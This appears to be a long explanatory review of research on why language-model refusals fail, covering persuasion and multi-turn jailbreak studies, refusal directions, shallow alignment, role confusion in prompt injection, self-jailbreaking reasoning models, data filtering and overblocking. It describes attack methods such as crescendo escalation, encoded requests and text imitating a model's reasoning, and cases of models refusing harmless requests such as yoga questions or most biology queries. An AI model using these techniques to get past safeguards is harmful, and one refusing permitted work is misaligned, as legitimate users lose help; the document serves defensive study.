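In a bookshop version of the authority test, both prompts might describe someone at the counter asking for a book's ending. The person is a stranger in the control prompt and a celebrated novelist in the other. If the chatbot reveals more endings to the novelist, the difference is due to who is asking.

An AI judge sorted the replies into no compliance, partial compliance, which named some materials but withheld key quantities or conditions, and full compliance. Its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of human raters. Across all the conversations, persuasion raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The results by principle were:

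| Principle | What the persuasive prompt adds | Control | With persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment | An easier, related request that the model has already fulfilled | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A close bond between the model's character and the asker | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | A suggestion that other people commonly do this | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | An asker with recognised expertise | 25% | 35% |
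| Scarcity | A limited time in which to answer | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour to the model | 24% | 31% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. This is strong evidence that the effect isn't specific to one company's training. However, the commitment principle accounts for much of the average increase. Across the other six principles, compliance rose by an average of about 12 points, from roughly 34% to 46%.

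Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, because the effects depended heavily on how they turned each principle into a prompt. Control compliance also varied, from 19% to 57%, even though the models and substances were the same throughout. That 38-point gap is larger than the increase from any principle. The supposedly neutral parts of a prompt, such as its format and the scene it sets, seem to matter at least as much as the persuasion.

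The choice of requests also limits how far the 16-point rise generalizes. After a pilot, the researchers picked substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. This was sensible, since an experiment can't detect a rise from 100%, and requests that models always refuse might show no change either. But the study therefore measured persuasion only on borderline requests, and it provides little evidence about whether praise or a famous name would have any effect on a request that a model always refuses. All three models are also the small or fast members of their families, and none is a leading model at the end of 2026.

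The effect was much smaller than the roughly 40 points in the preliminary study. Meincke and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more resistant. That seems plausible, but the preliminary study also used an easier request, which asked the model to insult the user. Neither study compared the same model with and without reasoning.

### Cisco's tests over several turns

The Wharton prompts were mostly short and fixed in advance, but a person who meets a refusal can try something else. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco researchers had got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini past their restrictions within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) covered the story under a headline that mentioned success rates of 88%. That figure matches the result for a different model, xAI's Grok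 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, in a Cisco report from two months earlier, so it shouldn't be read as the success rate against those three chatbots.

The earlier report is Conley and Chang's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), which gives Cisco's methods and figures in detail. They tested 15 closed models from five companies, using 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. The multi-turn attacks used five main families of strategy, among them role-play, reframing a refused request, and the gradual escalation that researchers call "crescendo". Some of the results were:

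| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 looks almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but attacks over several turns succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. The usual benchmarks mostly use single prompts, so anyone using them to choose between the two models would miss this difference.

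Cisco had previously tested eight open-weight models and found multi-turn success rates two to ten times higher than single-turn ones. It concludes that weakness over several turns is a structural property of today's leading models. The results for Amazon's Nova models don't fit this well, since all three resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts, by 26 to 35 percentage points. Extra turns can hardly have made the attacks harder, because an attacker can always stop after one. The single-turn and multi-turn tests probably differed in what they asked for and how. If so, part of the gap for the other models may also come from the choice of prompts. Conley and Chang describe their study as comparative rather than causal, which seems right.

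The researchers also deliberately included prompts known to work, and they tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. A customer of a well-defended service would probably succeed less often than the report's figures suggest. But the rates are per attack, and conversations averaged nearly five attacks each, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher.

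Averaged over the models, role-play was the most successful family at 29.89%, and crescendo the least at 20.04%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Wharton result, where building on earlier help had by far the largest effect. Meincke and colleagues measured how much a principle added to a matched control, on requests that models sometimes granted anyway, whereas Conley and Chang measured raw success on a deliberately difficult mixture of requests. Neither study supports a general claim about which pattern is strongest. In Cisco's tests, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy. Within each family, success rates for the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

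The comparison between the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast fills a gap in the Wharton work. In otherwise identical tests, turning reasoning on lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 44.83 percentage points, though more than 40% still succeeded. This suggests that reasoning before answering can help a model resist these attacks a lot, but one model family is thin evidence.

### Whether models are literally persuaded

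A person who is persuaded, in the ordinary sense, comes to believe something new, and the belief affects other things they say and do. A bookseller convinced that a customer had written the novel might congratulate her on it, and would stop discussing the ending if she then admitted she was joking. A persuasive prompt may instead merely resemble text that usually comes before a helpful answer, and the model continues the pattern.

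Meincke and colleagues lean towards the explanation that models learn this behaviour from patterns in their training. They point out that human writing is full of people who defer to experts, return favours and keep their commitments, and that later training rewards replies that seem polite and cooperative. A model could learn from both to yield to social pressure. They call the result "parahuman" and say that models lack subjective experience and understanding. However, their experiment measured compliance and doesn't test where the behaviour comes from or whether models have experience or understanding.

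Several findings fit the pattern account. Praise raised compliance, even though it has no bearing on whether a chatbot should reveal an ending. Changes to the control prompts that weren't meant to persuade also raised it. There is also evidence that what a model accepts can be unstable. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which user messages repeated the same falsehood to seven models throughout a conversation. Depending on the model, 0.08% to 12.3% of replies endorsed the falsehood. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it, which a person who had changed their mind wouldn't usually do.

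The commitment result is a particularly doubtful case of persuasion. In Meincke and colleagues' example, the model in the persuasive version first answers an easier question in full, while the control omits this exchange. The model may be trying to act consistently, as a person would, but it may also be following the example of its earlier answer. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the model the same answer and attributing it to another chatbot. If compliance rose just as much, consistency with its own past behaviour would not be the explanation.

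Other evidence looks more like persuasion in the full sense. The model in the bulk email case drew a further conclusion from what the man had told it, and reinterpreted the names of the datasets to fit. People often do the same once they have accepted a claim, even one they shouldn't have accepted. In the Wharton experiment, some models wrote in their reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up". A model that can identify flattery is doing more than reacting to friendly words, although this reasoning may not fully reflect what produced the answer.

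Persuasion still works on models with reasoning enabled. Meincke and colleagues argue that the susceptibility must therefore lie below the level of explicit reasoning, but this doesn't follow, because persuasion might work through the reasoning. The model might consider a false claim, find it credible and decide to help, which looks like what happened in the email case. To find out, researchers would have to check how often the persuasive claim appears in the reasoning before a model complies, and whether compliance falls when they remove it.

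*Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tests more directly whether the effects of persuasion last and carry over into an agent's later work. In some of its results, an appeal to authority made a shift more durable. With one persona, GPT-4.1 nano kept the new position in 75.0% of cases, compared with 46.4% in the baseline. With another persona, both figures were 64.3%. For Llama 3.1 8B with the first persona, the appeal lowered persistence from 75.0% to 57.1%. The percentages are all consistent with only 28 cases per group, and the models are small, so the results show little beyond an uneven effect.

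People can be persuaded to do something without changing their beliefs. They buy from salespeople who flatter them, for example, without concluding that the product is any better, and Cialdini's principles largely describe shortcuts of this kind. So evidence that a model responds to irrelevant cues doesn't show that it differs from a person who has been talked into something.

Better tests would look for other effects a belief should have. Suppose a customer tells the bookshop's chatbot that she edited the novel, and it reveals the ending. Researchers could ask it an unrelated question whose answer depends on her job, and see whether it still treats her as the editor. They could have her admit the lie and then ask about the last chapter of the sequel. They could also vary how believable the claim is while keeping the wording and length almost the same. If the chatbot's behaviour tracked the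 claim in all three tests, "persuaded" would be a fair description, whether or not the chatbot is conscious. Looking for a representation of the claim inside the network would be a useful further check.

On present evidence, "persuade" seems fairly accurate for claims about purpose and entitlement, since a model can weigh a statement, accept it and reason from it. It seems less accurate for escalation and half-finished documents, where the preceding text may be enough to make the model continue. The difference matters to developers because a model that accepts claims too easily needs practice in doubting them, while one that follows the preceding text needs practice in breaking off partway through, including after it has started to help.

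## Why trained refusals give way

In 2023, Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Their evidence came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which are now old models, but much of the later research on jailbreaks still relies on both ideas.

### Competing objectives

Pretraining teaches a chat model to write likely continuations, post-training teaches it to follow instructions, and safety training teaches it to decline certain requests. These behaviors are usually compatible, but a jailbreak can make them conflict, so that the model could decline only by ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or writing something very unlikely in ordinary text.

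Suppose a customer asks the bookshop's chatbot to finish a plot summary in the style of a publisher's catalogue. Following the instruction means completing the summary, and so does writing likely text, because catalogue entries rarely contain refusals. Only the training against spoilers favours stopping. If that training is too weak, the chatbot names the murderer, even though it would have declined to do so if asked directly.

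Wei and colleagues tested this idea by changing prompts in ways that should affect the results only if the idea was right. When a prompt steered GPT-4 towards starting its reply with words that seldom precede a refusal, the model answered seven of 32 harmful requests. It answered two when the prompt steered it towards a neutral greeting instead, and one when the requests were left plain. These numbers are small, but another pair of prompts showed the same pattern, with eight successes for one and none for the other.

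Making models bigger doesn't remove the conflict, because it is part of what the training optimises. Wei and colleagues point to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training they treat as the basis for GPT-4's. In simplified form, that training maximised

*reward* − *β* × *KL* + *γ* × *pretraining score*

The reward reflects how much graders like a reply. *KL* measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the starting model, and the last term rewards predicting ordinary text. The constants *β* and *γ* set how much these two terms count. The extra terms help the model keep its general abilities, but they also mean training always trades safety off against something else.

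Newer training can weaken the conflict between helpfulness and safety. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a helpful but completely unsafe reply earns nothing. Helpfulness therefore can't outweigh safety on the prompts that the training covers, but the habits from pretraining remain.

### Mismatched generalisation

A model's pretraining data is much larger and more varied than its safety training data. The model can therefore understand many inputs that its safety training never covered, and it may comply with a harmful request in one of those inputs instead of refusing.

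This is how the bookshop's chatbot might answer a spoiler question in Icelandic, if its pretraining text included Icelandic forums but the developer wrote all the training examples of spoiler questions in English. The no-spoilers rule would never have come into play, so helpfulness wouldn't have needed to outweigh it.

If this is right, a model can become more vulnerable by becoming more capable. Wei and colleagues found an example when they disguised 32 harmful requests in a standard computer encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the requests and gave a harmful answer to one, while GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to eleven. Role-play prompts worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, so greater capability didn't strengthen every attack.

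The results for Claude v1.3 suggest that a learned refusal can be very narrow. The model resisted every role-play prompt, probably because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play. It also refused a harmless question in the same format, so it may have learned to reject the format as much as the harm. For each of the 32 requests, some other method in the study still worked.

### What the two failures leave unexplained

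Competing objectives explains well why prompts work when they make the model seem to have already started helping, because stopping would be both unhelpful and an unlikely continuation of the text. Mismatched generalisation explains why hidden requests work. Fiction can involve both. An instruction to stay in character competes with the refusal, and the safety training may have included few scenes in which a murderer is exposed through dialogue.

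Claims about purpose and entitlement fit less well. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) places research and educational framings under competing objectives, arguing that they strengthen the drive to help and so weaken the safety constraint. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies harmful requests disguised as educational questions the same way. This classification seems right for a model that recognizes the excuse as false and helps anyway.

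But suppose the shop lets the novel's editor discuss the ending, and a customer falsely claims to be the editor. If the claim were true, answering would be both helpful and allowed, so helpfulness and the rule don't compete here. The chatbot has made a mistake of fact, and giving its safety training more weight would prevent that mistake only by making it turn away real editors too. Calling this mismatched generalisation, because the safety training included too few liars, would stretch the term to cover almost any mistake.

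Flattery is also hard to classify. Praise raised compliance in the Wharton experiments, perhaps because the models had learned to favour agreeable replies. That would be another competing objective, but the experiments didn't measure whether the models had this tendency.

The competing-objectives explanation is also easy to apply after the fact, since any successful jailbreak can be described as helpfulness training overriding safety training. Comparing matched prompts partly guards against this. Wei and colleagues could still confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the workings of their models. Researchers who use open-weight models can examine those workings directly.

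### One direction that controls refusal

As a model processes text, it represents each token, meaning a word or piece of a word, as a list of thousands of numbers called activations. One can picture the list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in this space correspond to recognisable properties, such as whether a text is positive or negative. To compare two directions *a* and *b*, researchers use their cosine similarity:

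cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They found that refusal in each model depended on one direction. When they suppressed it, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests answered many of them. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might cause strain.

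Both interventions require access to the network's internals, which a customer typing messages doesn't have, but a prompt can have a similar effect. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), a paper on defences, found that a model's activations aligned much less with the refusal direction when it processed jailbreak prompts.

The "single direction" of the title now looks like a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts that models should or do decline, ranging from requests for help with crimes to questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different sets typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

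Yet in the three models they tested, strengthening any of these directions had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for more information. Suppressing the safety direction left roughly 30% to 50% of refusals in place on the sets unrelated to safety. So refusal has more internal structure than Arditi and colleagues described, but safety refusals seem to share a control that a model can fail to activate.

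### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues' result doesn't show whether the direction represents the model's assessment that a request is harmful or only its tendency to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

The researchers looked at activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting that the chat software adds after the request. At the end of the request, activations grouped mostly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. The directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

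To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions were really different, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake, could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a LessWrong forum post, objected that answering "No" isn't refusing, since a true refusal would decline to answer. The research team accepted that the refusal direction may simply produce words that models use to refuse. Harmfulness and refusal would still be encoded separately, but "refusal" would sound more like a verbal habit than a decision.

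For jailbreaks, the important result is that the two signals can come apart. A bookshop chatbot could register that a question would spoil the novel and still answer it. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three kinds of successful jailbreak. Before the reply began, the pattern in Llama was:

| Kind of prompt | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
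| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active |
| Persona | Active | Suppressed |
| Reworded request | Suppressed | Active |
| Request hidden in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The persona result looks like competing objectives, because the model detects the harm and plays the role anyway. The hidden request looks like mismatched generalisation. The reworded request is harder to explain. Chua and colleagues conclude that successful attacks suppress the refusal signal, but here the signal was active and the model still complied. Either the measurement misses something or the signal doesn't determine what the model does.

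Playing a role may also weaken a model's refusals by moving it away from its usual assistant persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of models' default character, describes a conversation in which a user had Qwen 3 32B play an information broker engaged in insider trading, and reports that the model's activations moved far from those of that persona. When the researchers held the activations within their normal range, the model still accepted the role but refused harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. This is a single example, but it suggests that a model can play a character safely if it keeps enough of its ordinary dispositions.

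Most of the persuasion prompts that got past Qwen2 did so without literally persuading it, since they left its internal assessment of harm unchanged. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the internal harm signal, and it flagged 75% of these prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier.

Chua and colleagues' reworded requests did lower that assessment, so the answer probably varies with the prompt and the model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal in most of the models it covered, but the prompts that affected the signal most weren't the most successful.

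If jailbreaks work by separating the recognition of harm from refusal, training that ties the two together should make jailbreaks less effective. Chua and colleagues trained models to activate the signals for both on harmful requests and for neither on harmless ones. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen, and the models also refused fewer harmless requests. The explanation led to a defence that worked, which is some of the better evidence for it.

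### The first few words of a reply

Refusals also depend heavily on how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base versions, which had no safety training. On 330 harmful requests, about 96% of the chat models' replies opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I am unable".

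When Qi and colleagues made the base Llama and Gemma models start their replies with a refusal phrase, the rest of the reply was usually safe too. With the most effective phrase, harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A base model has learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining rarely go on to comply, so safety training can prevent many harmful replies by changing only the first few words.

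To see whether it had done so, the researchers measured how much the chat and base models disagreed at each position in a harmful answer. If the chat model gives a possible next token *w* the probability *p*(*w*) and the base model gives it *q*(*w*), their disagreement is

*KL* = Σ *p*(*w*) log [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)]

summed over all possible tokens. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models continued it much as a model without safety training would. As Qi and colleagues supplied more of the harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

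The bookshop's chatbot might reliably begin "I'm afraid I can't" when a customer asks about the ending. But if a reply somehow begins "The murderer is", the obvious next word is a name, and little in the chatbot's training discourages it. This fits the competing-objectives account and explains why half-finished documents can work as jailbreaks.

Training rarely teaches a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example replies don't normally start to give a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is graded on its own replies, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from. Qi and colleagues added training examples that start harmfully and turn into refusals, which often made models more resistant to jailbreaks.

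Later training has discouraged unsafe replies more strongly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training discouraged the tokens of these replies. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average across three models was 9.0 with the paper's method and 3.3 with a standard one.

Models may have the information they need to stop partway through a harmful reply. In Chua and colleagues' tests, the harm signal returned strongly during the first 32 tokens of replies to persona prompts and reworded requests, and more weakly for requests hidden in code. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly found that internal signs of harm grew as a harmful reply got longer, though the reply's wording didn't reveal them. A chatbot halfway through a spoiler may therefore detect the problem more clearly than when it read the question, but it has had little training in acting on this.

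### Mistaking whose words they are

A model receives its standing instructions, the user's message, its own reasoning and any web pages it has opened as one stream of text. Labels identify each part and determine how much authority it should have.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models often identify the role of a text by how it sounds rather than by its role label. They trained probes to detect which role a model internally assigned to each token. They used the same ordinary web text under different role labels, so the probes could learn only how the labels changed the activations.

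When the researchers then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, style almost completely overrode the labels. The model's reasoning got an average "reasoning" score of 85% with the correct labels, 83% without labels, and still 85% when the researchers labelled everything as the user's words.

Models are supposed to act on their own reasoning. Ye and colleagues exploited this by putting justifications for answering harmful requests into user messages, in a style that resembled the target model's reasoning. The attack succeeded 61% of the time on average. When they reworded the justifications to remove that style but keep the argument, the success rate fell to 10%.

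Absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, so the quality of the argument made little difference. In the bookshop example, the chatbot would reveal the ending because the customer is wearing a green shirt, having mistaken the customer's claim for its own conclusion. This is hard to describe as persuasion, since a chatbot weighing the argument would presumably have noticed how bad it was.

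The probes also predicted which attempts would work. Among 626 attempts, success rose from 9% for the text that registered least as reasoning to 90% for the text that registered most. Half of these attempts used the reworded versions, so this result partly repeats the comparison of styles. In a separate experiment without this overlap, the researchers hid the same command in web pages 1,000 times with different surrounding text. Success rose from 2% to 70% as the command registered more strongly as coming from the user. Even a plain statement that the user had written the command could shift how the model registered it.

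Role confusion helps explain why false claims of authority can work, which the two failures from 2023 don't explain well. Earlier advice to check where a claim comes from depends on the model being able to tell. Text also registered less as standing instructions the further it was from the start of the prompt, whatever its label. A no-spoilers rule at the end of a long system prompt might therefore influence the model less than one at the top.

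But many jailbreaks don't imitate a more trusted source. A customer who lies about having finished the novel is still speaking as a customer, and a chatbot could correctly attribute every word to the customer and still believe the lie. Ye and colleagues restrict their claim to attacks that impersonate another role. They also probed only four open-weight models, with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters, so applying the mechanism to the largest closed models is an extrapolation.

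### Whether reasoning about the rules helps

Most of these weaknesses seem to come from models reacting too quickly or following surface patterns, so one might expect a model that thinks about its policy before answering to resist jailbreaks better. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method for this with OpenAI's o-series models, and the GPT-5 training described earlier builds on it.

Methods before deliberative alignment used written rules only to decide which replies to reward, so the model had to infer the rules from many examples. Deliberative alignment instead trains the model on reasoning that cites the rules.

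In an example from OpenAI, a user disguised a request for help in evading the police. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the message, noted that the user was trying to trick it, went through the policy and refused. A bookshop chatbot could handle the Icelandic question in the same way, by translating it and recalling the rule about endings. Reasoning can turn an unfamiliar input into a familiar one, which directly addresses mismatched generalisation. It also lets the model weigh competing demands before it writes the opening words of a reply.

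The method seems to have helped. OpenAI found that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and was also less likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful. The two models differed in much more than their safety training, so this doesn't show how much the rules contributed. Cisco's comparison of Grok with reasoning on and off is better controlled but covers only one model family. *SAVeR²* (2026) reported that training a small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, to reason about safety raised its defence rate on a set of jailbreak prompts from 84% to 100%. That result is encouraging, but the set was fixed and attackers can write new prompts.

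Learning to reason about rules doesn't make a model apply them consistently. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) to imitate the safety reasoning of stronger ones, then sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt. For a significant share of the prompts on which a model had failed, more than half of its replies were safe. A user who is refused five times could therefore get a harmful reply by sending the same prompt a sixth time.

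The unsafe replies also resembled what the model would have produced before this training. Choosing the reply whose activations least resembled the original model's cut attack success by an average of 28.2% to 35.4%, depending on the benchmark. The training had apparently added new reasoning without fully replacing the old dispositions.

Reasoning also gives an attacker something to imitate. The GPT-5 models that Ye and colleagues tested had learned to reason about policy, and standard jailbreaks almost never worked on them. Text that imitated their reasoning worked 17% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was over 80% for o4-mini and the gpt-oss models, so the newer safety training may have helped, but it didn't solve the problem.

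A model can reason its way out of refusing with no attacker involved. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied open-weight models that developers had trained to reason about mathematics, science or code without safety examples. They gave the models 313 plainly harmful requests that offered no justification. Under 5% of answers were harmful before the reasoning training, and between 60% and 95% were harmful afterwards.

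In many of these cases the model produced an excuse that the user hadn't given. Asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. Others treated a question as hypothetical or meant for a story. A bookshop chatbot might similarly reason that a customer asking about the murderer had probably finished the novel already. People use the same excuses in jailbreaks. Yong and Bach searched one model's training data for the phrases it commonly used and didn't find them, so the model probably drew on what it had learned before that training.

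The models complied even though they could usually recognize the harm. They classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe when asked directly, and in over 85% of the cases with an invented excuse, they had noted the harm in their reasoning. Measurements inside one model, s1.1-7B, showed that its internal harm signal weakened as the excuses accumulated, while its tendency to comply grew. When the researchers strengthened that signal again partway through the reasoning, refusals returned.

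Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training of s1.1-7B made the model refuse over 95% of harmful requests, and it still reasoned about as well as before.

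## Can jailbreaks be eliminated?

Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and the UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. That record could mean that nobody has succeeded yet or that nobody ever will. The argument for "never" usually draws on five premises:

1. The model keeps the ability to produce the withheld content.
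2. Some legitimate users need that content.
3. The model can't verify who is asking.
4. Possible inputs vastly outnumber training examples.
5. Attackers can study a defence once it is in place and adapt to it.

The first three are enough to support the answer "never fully". In the earlier example, two customers tell the bookshop's chatbot in the same words that they have finished a novel, and one of them is lying. The chatbot receives the same input *x* from both, so the probability of a spoiler, *P*(ending | *x*), is the same for both. Training can raise or lower that probability only for both customers at once. A more intelligent chatbot would have the same problem, because the text doesn't show which customer is lying.

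This argument fails if any of its three premises is false. A chatbot with no information about the ending couldn't reveal it. If no customer had a good reason to discuss the ending, the shop could have the chatbot refuse to discuss it with anyone. If the chatbot could identify the customers who had read the book, it could discuss the ending only with them.

For content that no legitimate user needs, the last two premises support only the claim that jailbreaks haven't been eliminated yet, not that they can't be. Developers can't check every possible input because there are too many, but it doesn't follow that the model must fail on one of them. A calculator gets sums right even though nobody has tested it on every one. Attackers who adapt will find a weakness sooner, but only if there is one.

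### Removing the knowledge

Developers could try to make the first premise false by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. EleutherAI, a research group that took part, argued in a blog post that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to be much help with something it knows nothing about.

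The researchers' filter first flagged documents containing at least two suspicious keywords, about 8% of the pretraining set. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document. In another, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did poorly on biology questions used as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and their general abilities didn't suffer.

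O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. The researchers admit that this isn't much computing for a determined attacker. They think good training text may be harder to get, since the stand-in dataset and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make.

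Dropping whole documents from the training data is crude because otherwise harmless documents can contain unwanted information. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead labelled individual tokens and stopped the model from learning to predict the unwanted ones, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as badly as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent was only about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models got larger.

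The filtered models scored around chance on multiple-choice medical exams but did not get noticeably worse at biology or other subjects. They also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. This is reassuring because some earlier work suggested that a model has to know about a danger to properly refuse requests about it.

Developers can also combine filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeatedly trained a model away from medical text while pretraining it on filtered data. To restore medical knowledge to a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone.

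A trial at Anthropic had a more modest result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. Measured against guessing, the reduction was

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%,

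so about two-thirds of the measurable knowledge remained. Chen and colleagues had chosen a setting that caused no significant loss on their tests of harmless abilities.

It's hard to know how much leading developers filter what their models train on. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity material from an open-weight model's training data. But Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the big companies "don't really tell you anything" about their pretraining.

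Filtering has other limits besides the small size of the models in these studies. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, for example through a search tool. Similarly, a bookshop chatbot that had never seen the novel could spoil it after reading one review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Finding flaws in software probably depends more on general programming skill than on specific facts that can be removed, so a developer might have to make the model worse at programming to prevent it.

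Finally, filtering removes the knowledge for legitimate users too. This is acceptable for content with hardly any legitimate use, where filtering could make a jailbreak nearly useless. But a model that scored around chance on medical exams would be of little use to a medical researcher.

### Refusing everyone

A developer can leave the knowledge in the model and have the model refuse everyone who asks for it. This does less harm when few people have a good reason to ask, and for this reason the UK AI Security Institute suggests that misuse may be easier to defend against when the knowledge involved has fewer benign uses.

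Biology has many benign applications. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A request for help with either could look much like a request for help with a weapon.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that building a more precise classifier would delay the release by weeks or months. So people who asked Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms could get an answer from a less capable model. The August update let most everyday questions through, but Fable 5 still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic conceded that this left the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

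Even a very accurate filter blocks many legitimate requests when malicious ones are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000,000 requests are malicious, and that a filter catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Malicious | Legitimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sent | 100 | 999,900 |
| Blocked | 99 | 9,999 |
| Allowed | 1 | 989,901 |

The filter blocks about 10,000 legitimate requests to stop 99 malicious ones, so fewer than one block in a hundred is correct. For half of its blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block only about one in 10,000 legitimate requests.

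A second filter can help a lot. If it had the same error rates, made its mistakes independently and reviewed everything the first had flagged, the two together would block about 100 legitimate requests and 98 malicious ones. In practice, both filters would probably misclassify the same ambiguous requests, so the gain would be smaller.

Whether it is worth turning away legitimate users depends on the harm prevented. Turning away 10,000 customers to prevent 99 spoilers would be absurd, but it might be justified if those 99 requests could lead to an epidemic. Blocking is also much less of a burden on users if they get an answer from a slightly weaker model instead of no answer.

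### Checking who is asking

The argument from identical messages assumes that the message is the system's only input. A developer can add a fact from outside the conversation, such as a verified account status *v*, and the probability of answering becomes *P*(answer | *x*, *v*). Two people who send the same words can then get different replies.

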